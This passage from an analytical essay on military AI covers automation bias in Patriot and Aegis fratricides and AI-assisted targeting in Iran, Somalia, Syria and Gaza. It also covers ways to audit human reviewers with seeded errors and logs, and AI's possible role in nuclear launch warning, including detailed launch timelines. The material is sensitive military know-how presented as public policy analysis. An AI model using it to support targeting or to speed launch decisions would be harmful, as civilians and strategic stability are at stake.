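The crew had almost no independent information. The missing IFF reply may have looked like confirmation that the object was hostile, but the computer already used a missing reply as one of its criteria for classifying an object as a missile.

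Commanders then tried to add a second check by keeping the Patriots in automatic mode but having crews put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, describes how this went wrong on 2 April. Radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant this as a preparation, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

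The man who ordered the launchers to be made ready apparently didn't realise that his order was the final step. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports the official finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. If the same interference misled both batteries and the command centre relied on their reports, all three judgements rested on one piece of evidence and did not confirm one another.

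Investigators also found that soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC report reposted by NBC News Clone. Hawley thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and that it was unfair for an Army board to recommend a reprimand for the officer.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Its batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. By that measure the system looks extremely accurate, but two of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The share is this high because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles,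 which is the same base-rate problem as in the invented example.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, because the largely automatic procedures were designed for a heavy missile attack, not a sky full of friendly aircraft. Hawley agrees that crews trusted the system too much but doubts that people can supervise it reliably. An Army general told Hawley's laboratory that the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's classifications. In 2017, Hawley wrote that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events didn't follow the script, and that soldiers moved to other jobs before they had mastered this one. He would still keep automatic mode, because people could not keep up with a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

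### When the machine is right, or there is no machine

In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, the ship's Aegis system correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Kahn and colleagues describe this as people rejecting a correct output. CSET says the crew did not seem to recognise the information, which is a different kind of failure. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and sailors who misread a screen under stress don't necessarily distrust it. Telling them to be more sceptical of the computer would not have helped.

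CSET contrasts the Navy, which taught Aegis crews to rely on human judgement, with the Army, which taught Patriot crews to trust the machine. Crews from both services shot down aircraft they should have protected. A few accidents can't show which policy is safer, but they do show that an armed force can't solve the problem simply by favouring human judgement over the machine.

People also make many mistakes without a recommendation from software. Two days after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he mistook for an enemy one. In the aircraft experiment, the cadets got 23% of the practice pictures wrong although they had no time limit and no bad advice. People aren't much better protected against a colleague's mistakes either, since the cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from a human analyst as after advice from an AI. Here too,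 a fair test would compare people using the software with the same people working without it, which can't be done from the software's accuracy alone.

It can also be hard to say whether a person or a machine made the mistake. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The ship's crew mistook the jet it hit for a Houthi cruise missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports the Navy's findings that the ship's data links and its system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) had been failing, and that the sailors on watch didn't know IFF was not working. The crew also failed to follow procedures, and ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Investigators held the captain responsible because the information available to him, taken as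 a whole, did not justify the shot, but they also said his team was unable to help him understand the situation.

### What a meaningful check requires

These cases suggest some conditions for a check that could catch a machine's errors:

- The reviewer has evidence that the software has not already used. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost none.
- The reviewer knows how the system tends to fail and whether its parts are working now. Hawley wants crews to practise on hard cases until they learn when to trust it.
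- The reviewer knows exactly what his or her own action will do, which the officer who ordered "ready" did not.
- There is enough time to look, and refusing is a normal result that nobody has to justify more than an approval.

Some of this work could happen before a system goes into service. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a proposal from an American advocacy group, calls for certification before the military awards a contract, to establish where a system can be trusted and where it will probably fail. Reviewers would then have more to rely on than the seller's assurances. The military would have to repeat the certification whenever the software or the war changed.

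Armed forces could also measure whether their reviewers catch errors. The easiest number to collect is the rejection rate. In the invented example, the careful reviewer rejects 540 of the 1,890 names, or 29%, and the hasty one rejects 144, or 8%. But a reviewer who rejected names at random could match the careful reviewer's 29% and leave the proportion of fighters unchanged. A low rate may also mean that the software makes few errors. The rejection rate becomes useful alongside a separate estimate of how many recommendations are wrong. If a detailed audit of a sample finds that half are wrong and reviewers reject only 8%, most of the errors must be getting through.

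Seeded errors are a better test. Trainers mix recommendations they know are wrong with real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. They should also count the valid targets that reviewers reject, because otherwise reviewers could pass by rejecting everything. The test needs enough cases to give a precise result. If a unit catches 25 of 50 seeded errors, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. Exercises are the safest place for this test, because a seeded error in live operations could kill someone unless the system is certain to block it after approval. Invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones. To measure how much the software's label influences reviewers, trainers could show half of them the same evidence without the label.

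Logs would show what reviewers do when nobody is testing them. They should record which evidence a reviewer opened and for how long, what the software recommended, which mode the weapon was in and what investigators later found at the site. The Defense Science Board complained that there was often too little data to determine exactly why the 2003 incidents happened. A log can't show whether an officer who had a video open for eight seconds was thinking about it. But if officers who open the video catch far more seeded errors than those who don't, their commanders will know to insist that officers open it.

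## Has AI changed who wins battles and how many civilians die?

An army with AI could win more battles and kill fewer civilians, or it could kill more civilians and still lose, so AI's effects on battles won and on civilian deaths each need their own evidence.

We could measure the software's military advantage by comparing the results of two forces with the same aircraft, missiles, intelligence and control of the air, only one of which has the software. We could measure its effect on civilian harm by comparing civilian deaths with and without it under the same rules, especially the same limit on how many civilian deaths a commander may accept. We would need to count total deaths as well as deaths per strike, because software that halves the deaths per strike saves nobody if it doubles the number of strikes. No armed force seems to have published either comparison from a real war, so the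 evidence comes from cases where several things changed at once.

### The first day of Epic Fury

The United States and Israel began an air war against Iran on 28 February 2026. The US part is called Operation Epic Fury. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials attribute this partly to software. According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, Admiral Cooper said AI tools could shorten work from "hours and sometimes even days" to seconds. Hvylya, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that Maven, running with Claude, suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates.

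Caine instead credited "months, and in some cases, years, of deliberate planning" against this set of targets, as Lopez reports in *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, a Pentagon news report. Cyber and space units first disrupted Iranian communications. More than 100 aircraft then took off in the first wave, and missiles from across the region hit hundreds of targets that planners had chosen in advance. The United States soon had local air superiority. Software may still have helped planners build the target list.

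Later counts fit this explanation. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* gives the official two-day total, and Israel National News quotes Cooper's total for just under 100 hours. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) give the next two totals. The last count is the Pentagon AI chief's figure of 13,000 in 38 days.

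| Time since the start | Targets struck | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1,000+ | 1,000 |
| 48 hours | 1,250+ | 250 |
| Just under 100 hours | Nearly 2,000 | About 350 |
| 13 days | About 6,000 | About 450 |
| 29 days | 11,000+ | About 310 |
| 38 days | 13,000 | About 220 |

The pace fell by about three-quarters on the second day, although Maven presumably worked as well as it had on the first. The pace then recovered to about 450 targets a day. AI is more likely to have made a difference in this later period, when staff had to find mobile launchers, but by then American aircraft could also fly more freely over Iran. The campaign averaged about 14 targets an hour over its 38 days, a small fraction of Maven's claimed output. Aircraft, weapons or the number of targets worth hitting therefore probably limited the campaign more than the software did.

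The boldest claim about productivity came from Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, in a clip that Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* replayed. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the same work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Even with the lower figure of 50 people, that implies a very large gain:

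*2003: 50 people × 26 weeks ÷ 1,000 targets = 1.3 person-weeks per target*

*2026: 1 person × 2 weeks ÷ 2,000 targets = 0.001 person-weeks per target*

This is a 1,300-fold improvement. Sankar also said that the software makes American personnel "50 times more productive than the adversary", which is a different comparison and would require data on Iranian planners. Sankar's figure of two weeks for one person is also hard to reconcile with the months and years Caine described, though Sankar may have been counting only one stage of the work.

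### Did more targets bring the war's aims closer?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the aims were to destroy Iran's missiles, its missile production and its navy, and to make sure it never had nuclear weapons. The bombing achieved much of this. Caine said Iranian ballistic-missile attacks fell by 90% and drone attacks by 83% in about the first ten days. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War*, written in October, the war met many of its original military goals and sank most of Iran's navy.

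It fell short on the others. Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026) reports that the United States struck roughly 800 drone storage sites and every factory that made Shahed attack drones, yet up to half of Iran's drones may have survived. Caine described the missile industry as "shattered", but Long War Journal notes that Iran kept launching missiles throughout the campaign. An analyst at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that Iran also kept its system of government and about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, while its opponents used up expensive munitions that they can't quickly replace.

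By July, Chatham House had concluded in *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) that Washington had not achieved its central objectives. Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, described Iran as dictating the terms of peace. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

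That criticism is more convincing than the article's headline. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely worked as programmed. It could help find a missile store, but Washington could not learn from a list of buildings how to reopen a strait or persuade a government to give up its uranium. Cooper reportedly told the Pentagon in July that US forces had largely exhausted their list of targets in Iran, according to the Wattan News Agency's Arabic summary of the article. Finding targets faster has little value at that point.

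AI may still have given an advantage. Without it, the United States might have lost more aircraft or run short of weapons sooner. But any advantage has to be weighed against the software's errors. Wattan's summary includes a CNN report that intelligence produced by AI had led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces had reportedly moved to force an inspection of the ship before the mistake was discovered. If this third-hand account is right, the harm from one false report might have outweighed the benefit of thousands of correct ones.

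### What AI has contributed in Ukraine

People steer most of the drones in Ukraine, so the share of Russian casualties caused by drones is weak evidence of AI's effect. In remarks to the BBC quoted by Arab News, Yuriy Myronenko, a former deputy defence minister, said AI analysed more than 50,000 front-line video streams a month and put the targets it identified on a map. That figure measures the software's workload. Estimating its effect would require knowing how many of those targets analysts would otherwise have missed, and what happened to them.

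For terminal guidance, the published numbers at least allow a rough check. In 2024 about 0.5% of Ukraine's new drones had AI guidance. Suppose the army used all its drones equally, and take CSIS's doubtful hit rates at face value, at 75% with guidance and 15% without. Out of 1,000 drones:

*guided: 5 × 0.75 ≈ 4 hits*

*unguided: 995 × 0.15 ≈ 149 hits*

Guided drones would then account for between 2% and 3% of all hits, so AI guidance can't explain why drones had become so deadly by the end of 2024. But if Ukraine reached its goal of putting guidance on half of the drones it bought in 2025, the same rates would give 375 guided hits and 75 unguided ones, making guided drones responsible for five-sixths of the total. The effect of AI guidance could have gone from negligible to very large within about a year, but nobody outside the two armies has the numbers to check.

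Hitting more targets does not necessarily change who wins, either. Russia puts similar guidance on its own cheap drones, and if both armies hit more targets, more soldiers may die without the front moving.

Ukraine could measure the effect fairly easily. It buys guidance in batches, so some crews receive it before others. If commanders chose the first crews at random and compared them with the crews still waiting, in the same sector during the same weeks, differences in skill, weather and jamming would mostly cancel out.

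### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab as lessons were beginning. State media first reported five deaths, then raised the number in steps to 85, and officials gave 108 by the evening, according to Hengaw's *Dozens of schoolgirls killed in missile strike near IRGC base in Minab* (2026). Eikdar (2026) pointed out in *What Happened at the Bombed School in Minab?* that photographs showed far fewer than a hundred graves.

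Later work has removed most of that doubt. AP (2026) reconstructed the strike, and Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes months of research to identify the dead by name. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* gives two more Iranian figures, which Reuters could not confirm.

| Source | Deaths | Basis or detail |
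|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, quoted by AP | At least 108 | Bodies on the first day, which the doctors thought was an undercount |
| Iranian state media, quoted by AP | About 150, then 168 | Announcements over the following days |
| Iran's ambassador in Geneva, quoted by Reuters | 150 | Students only |
| Iranian Red Crescent, quoted by Reuters | 175 | No breakdown given |
| Airwars | 157–168 | 157 named people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger |

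Airwars' range is the best estimate because it starts from names.

US military investigators soon came to believe American forces were probably responsible. In its introductory note to Mohammadi's *The Children of Minab* (2026), the organisation Femena identifies the weapons as American Tomahawk missiles and says the school was hit several times. AP could not verify how many missiles hit it.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but officials described it to Bloomberg, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* relays their account. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site. Satellite images showed a wall, separate entrances and a playground. One analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in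 a system not connected to that database. The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

Al Jazeera (2026) argued in March that the attack was probably deliberate. The officials' account makes it more likely that the attack was a mistake, but it comes anonymously from the institution that carried out the strike, which would rather admit to using an old database than to attacking children intentionally.

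US forces used Maven in the campaign, but Washington has not disclosed whether they used AI for this strike. If the school was on a target list from before the war, Maven may only have passed on an old mistake. It might also have flagged the school as a target or moved it up the ranking, or its speed might have left no one time to check a recent image. A published record of how the school got onto the strike list would show which of these happened.

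The database would have listed the school as a military site even without the software, so planners in 2003 could have made the same mistake. But Maven is meant to bring together information from separate systems. If the 2019 note had appeared beside the target, someone might have removed the school from the list. The officials' account therefore supports improving the software as much as relying on it less.

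### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether AI makes civilian deaths more common. The closest thing to a measurement is an analysis that Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026. It covers Somalia, where the United States has bombed the armed group al-Shabaab for years, and compares the two years before Project Maven's computer vision arrived at the Baledogle airbase with the two years after. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) dates the arrival to December 2017, relying on Manson's book. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) lists the analysis's figures.

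| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | × 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | × 3.2 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | × 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About × 1.4 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths comes from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher rate accounts for the other 19 deaths.

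The change in the rate may be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would still occur roughly a quarter of the time.

The rules for US strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. This removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, according to The Intercept (2020). Under the earlier rules, US forces could attack only suspected al-Shabaab members whom they judged to be a threat to the United States. The directive let them kill anyone they considered a member, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The new rules came nine months before Maven, so the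 "before" period covers both the strict rules and the looser ones.

Later years suggest that presidents matter more than software. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia* counts 219 attacks in Trump's first term, 51 under Joe Biden and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Strikes fell by three-quarters under Biden even though the Pentagon kept developing Maven. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* summarises a separate investigation of 884 air operations in four countries, which also linked civilian casualties to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm a commander may accept. Maven could still have helped carry out more strikes when an administration wanted them.

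The counts are uncertain. Airwars compiles them from sources that include news reports, military statements and Somali social media. *Appendix A* (2023), a legal researcher's analysis of the same data, found 329 likely US strikes, of which US Africa Command (AFRICOM) had claimed 245. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007. The new study's minimums add up to 104 for just four years, so it probably includes strikes with a weaker link to US forces. AFRICOM has rejected some outside findings. When Amnesty International reported civilian deaths from strikes in late 2017, an official called its conclusions incorrect, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*.

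The Intercept acknowledges these other factors and says the Pentagon's secrecy makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases. Its narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is fair, but there is no good evidence that Maven increased harm either. Under the looser rules, deaths per strike might have risen even more without Maven.

Maven's early performance gives some reason for suspicion. Manson reports that in new terrain under uncertain conditions, the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and at times less than 10%. The Intercept does not apply those figures to Somalia, where the developers had collected their first training footage. Colin Carroll, who oversaw Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, which suggests that the software's users felt less pressure to avoid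 mistakes there.

### Barisha: a correct detection and a bad strike

One strike connects Maven to civilian casualties more directly. One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Three farm workers were driving home about 300 metres away. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters killed two of the men, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

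If this account is right, the men might have driven past unnoticed without Maven. But the software made no obvious mistake. It correctly detected a vehicle, and people treated that vehicle as a threat. A more accurate detector would have found it too. Tests that count only correct detections would record the event as a success.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through Manson's book, so other cases may remain unknown.

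### Gaza: more targets and looser limits

In Gaza, Israel changed its targeting software and its rules on civilian deaths at about the same time. The officers who described Lavender to +972 also said that, early in the war, the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. It had previously allowed none. The IDF says its commanders weigh the expected harm in each attack. If the officers are right, the army had many more people to target and was allowed to attack many more of them in places where civilians would die.

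The two changes would have multiplied each other's effects. In a hypothetical example, analysts produce 10 targets a day without the software and 100 with it. Commanders may strike 10% of those targets under strict limits and 80% under loose ones.

| Strikes per day | Strict limits | Loose limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the software** | 1 | 8 |
| **With the software** | 10 | 80 |

Going from one strike to 80 adds 79. The software alone would add 9, and the looser limits alone would add 7. The other 63 happen only because both changed. Removing either change would prevent all 63, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of them AI caused.

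For Gaza, even these four numbers are unknown. The closest case to the lower-left box is the 2021 war, when Israel had begun to use the Gospel and Unit 8200's scoring tool under limits that the officers describe as stricter. But that war was far shorter and had more modest aims, so we could learn little about the effect of either change from a lower death toll.

The total number of deaths in Gaza can't show whether AI changed how many civilians died, because it includes people who died in ground fighting, in strikes on targets that analysts chose without AI, and in attacks that commanders would have ordered anyway. The officers' testimony about Lavender and the phone-tracking system is better evidence of how AI could have contributed, though it was the army that decided to attack people in their family homes.

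### The claim that precision protects civilians

Defenders of military AI argue that it spares civilians because it helps soldiers see what they are attacking. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Palantir's statement, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, contains no figures.

The most favourable numbers may come from Iran. In under 100 hours, US forces hit nearly 2,000 targets with a little more than 2,000 munitions, about one per target. Homeland Security Newswire reports more than 1,000 Iranian civilian deaths. US forces had struck 13,000 targets after 38 days, so 1,000 deaths would be about 0.08 per target, compared with about 0.5 per strike in Somalia.

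This comparison is too crude to prove much. One strike can include several targets, the death count may be too low, and many of the targets were ships and bunkers far from homes. Guided weapons existed long before Maven, and an accurate missile can still kill civilians when the target is wrong. Minab alone accounts for up to a sixth of the thousand deaths, so the average depends heavily on how many mistakes of that size occur.

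There is a better argument for software that helps identify civilians, though nobody has yet shown that it is in regular use. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for protecting civilians, says that failures to identify civilians contributed to many of the deaths in the investigation of 884 air operations. Software could help prevent some of those failures, for example by searching for signs of children before a strike or warning that a file is ten years old. Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on autonomy and AI at the Center for Naval Analyses, told *Newsweek* that armed forces need to build such tools into their systems. Otherwise, he said, faster targeting may only speed up existing mistakes.

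Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026) reports that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of these systems, worries that each program passes its errors on to the next. If four programs in a row were each right 95% of the time, and nothing corrected their errors, the final result would be right about 81% of the time. A program that compares independent sources could instead remove errors. Whether errors accumulate or are removed depends on the design, and on whether anyone looks for evidence that would rule a target out.

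In Somalia, for example, there were 2.4 times as many strikes, so deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% just to keep total deaths from rising. Defenders could reply that air strikes sometimes save lives by replacing ground battles or shortening a war, and that those lives should count too. Neither effect is visible in the Somali data so far.

### Records that could answer the question

Armed forces hold much of the missing information. To separate the effects of AI from those of rules, weapons and strategy, they would have to release at least these records:

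- Every target that the software flagged or recommended, including those that people rejected, and every target that people found without it.
- When each target entered the database and when someone last checked it.
- The limit on civilian deaths in force that day, the number the staff expected, and the number investigators later found.
- The weapon, the aircraft and the time from first detection to strike, with an assessment of what the strike achieved.
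- The dates on which each unit received the software and each major update.

The last of these would allow a comparison like the one proposed for Ukrainian drone crews, as long as the rules did not change on the same dates. The first may be the hardest to obtain. According to Oliverio, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa told Congress in September that complex AI systems can make it hard to reconstruct how a particular recommendation came about. The military would have to save the inputs and the software version at the time of each recommendation.

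Publishing all this during a war could show an enemy what the sensors can see, so a government could delay publication or let independent investigators examine the records in secret. The Pentagon can report on individual strikes. In 2026 it told Congress that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). But in 2025 its Africa Command (AFRICOM) stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm for Somalia, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

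Some of the work is already done. The Pentagon could start with the Minab investigation and the second review of the Barisha strike.

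## Could AI bring about a nuclear launch?

The evidence on AI and nuclear launches comes mainly from launch procedures, old false alarms and a survey experiment. It suggests four ways AI could contribute to a launch. Software could report an attack that isn't happening, or give a leader a slanted picture of a real crisis. AI that finds hidden missiles could frighten a rival into firing first. A government could also build a system that launches weapons by itself.

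### From the satellite to the launch crew

More is public about the American procedure than any other. It starts with satellites that detect the heat of a missile's exhaust and with radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, describes the checks that follow. Analysts judge whether an attack is plausible in the current international situation. Two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, have to agree. Officers then discuss the threat in a conference, which often ends without anyone calling the president.

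If the threat still looks serious, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options. The military can advise, but the president has the authority to order a launch (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

Bruce Blair, a disarmament specialist and former missile launch officer, worked out how fast all this would have to happen if Russia fired land-based missiles. The table is based on *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019).

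| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the exhaust plume |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and dial in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command describes the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles, and the teams confirm the attack |
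| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–18 | The president gives the order and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room sends the order to the crews |
| 20–22 | The crews check the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

Lewis writes in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that once the president orders a launch, nobody can countermand the order, even if the alarm turns out to be false. The order is therefore the final step, although the crews still have to carry it out. Blair adds that advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, in exercises and in real events. He also knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

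### How long would a president have?

Blair's timeline leaves the president about seven minutes to decide. Another Congressional Research Service (2024) paper puts the figure at less than 10, which is also the upper limit Blair gave in The Japan Times (2017). Lewis allows two or three minutes at best, because so much of the half-hour is spent establishing that an attack is under way. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's much larger figure, 18 to 28 minutes, covers both warning and decision.

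The calculation is simple:

*time to decide = flight time − time to inform the president − time to carry out the order*

In Blair's timeline the first warheads arrive after 27 minutes. It takes 10 minutes to inform the president and another 10 from the president's decision until the last silo missile has left. A submarine can fire from much closer. Flight times vary with distance, but suppose its missile needs 15 minutes to reach the silos:

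*land-based missile: 27 − 10 − 10 = 7 minutes*

*submarine-launched missile: 15 − 10 − 10 = −5 minutes*

In the submarine case, the silos are destroyed before the order could take effect. Some missiles might escape if everyone moved faster, but even the fastest timing in a 1975 RAND report would be two minutes too slow. That report found that Minuteman missiles could be high in the air about seven minutes after a decision (National Security Archive, 2019). A false alarm about a submarine missile off Oregon made William Odom, a colonel on President Carter's national security staff, "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*.

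The deadline exists because land-based missiles sit in fixed silos, which a Russian attack could destroy. American submarines at sea can survive the attack and fire later. In Blair's timeline, they start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, by which time the first Russian warheads have exploded. A president who waits might lose the land-based missiles but could still retaliate.

Chambers and colleagues nevertheless recommend keeping the option of a quick launch. They argue that Russia is less likely to attack the silos if it can't be sure the missiles will still be in them. They also say that American policy is not to rely on launching before impact, so a president would feel strong pressure to launch quickly only in a massive and very unlikely attack. Critics answer that the option exposes the country every day to the consequences of a false alarm, while the attack it is meant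 to deter may never come.

### Who gets the minutes that software saves?

AI could speed up only part of the first 10 minutes. Software might assess the satellite signal immediately, saving the three minutes between detection and the first report. But the next five minutes are spent reaching people by telephone, and software can't change when a missile comes within range of a ground radar.

Suppose better software and communications together cut the first 10 minutes to four:

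*land-based missile: 27 − 4 − 10 = 13 minutes*

*submarine-launched missile: 15 − 4 − 10 = 1 minute*

Faster warning gives the president almost twice as long to think in the first case. In the second, it makes a previously impossible launch barely possible, and the president has one minute to decide on it. If military planners then decide that the president must be ready to use this new option, faster warning will have created a rushed decision.

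There is some precedent for this. In the 1960s, American officers worried that submarine missiles could destroy their silos, and a 1968 Strategic Air Command history suggested that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer". The Carter and Reagan administrations later wrote launch on warning and launch under attack into the war plan. New weapons could also offset any time the software saves. Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines near the coast to reach their targets undetected.

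Faster assessment therefore helps the president only if the deadline stays the same. Without the need to save the silo missiles, the president could wait for hours, which is far more time than any software could add. Chambers and colleagues think dropping that need would weaken deterrence, but they too want forces and communications that can survive an attack, so that a president has less reason to hurry.

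### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Five alarms from the late Cold War show how differently false positives can arise in nuclear warning.

| Date | What went wrong | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Someone loaded a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the live American warning system | NORAD, the US–Canadian warning command, found the error before the president's adviser had called him |
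| 14 March 1980 | Soviet missiles took off near the Kuril Islands, and the projected area of one track included part of North America | Officers held a threat conference and then ended it |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty computer chip produced signs of a Soviet attack | Officers held another threat conference and judged the warning false |
| 6 June 1980 | Computers produced almost the same data again | Staff contained it below the level of a threat conference |
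| 26 September 1983 | A Soviet warning system reported an American attack | The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not report it upwards |

In 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. National security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false, according to another National Security Archive page. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), a memo, describes a missile warning in March 1980. During another false warning on 6 June 1980, some bomber crews started their engines (The White House, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack*, 1980).

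Defence secretary Harold Brown told Carter that he considered the situation very serious. He admitted, as quoted in Time, that the automated parts of the system might occasionally produce "ambiguous or misleading indications". But he saw no chance that anyone would take an irreversible step because of ambiguous computer data. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Brown's advice was to expect another false alert and trust "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis.

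An AI filter would have helped with some of these alarms more than others. In 1979 the screens showed a realistic Soviet attack because the test data was designed to simulate one. A program that looked only at that data might well have confirmed the attack. Comparing it with the satellites and radars would have revealed a contradiction, but an officer would also have found this by telephone. The faulty chip also caused an error between the sensors and the screen, which a simple automatic cross-check should have caught.

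The Kuril launches were real, and better tracking software might have narrowed the projected area sooner. This is probably the strongest case for AI among the five. The usual explanation for Petrov's alarm is that Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile exhaust. Software trained on many such reflections could have recognised this one, but software that had never seen them could have been as wrong as the system it was checking. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) worry that the next officer in Petrov's position may simply trust the machine.

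No false alarm has ever led to a launch, and Chambers and colleagues point out that staff identified every American one before a president had to decide. This is reassuring, but five alarms are a small sample. Even if each had carried a 45% risk of a mistaken launch, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting through all five safely:

*0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.05*

The true risk was surely much lower, because officers had other sensors to check and no president came close to giving an order. But we have to infer this from the safeguards, because the record is too short to prove it.

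### Why a better filter still leaves doubt

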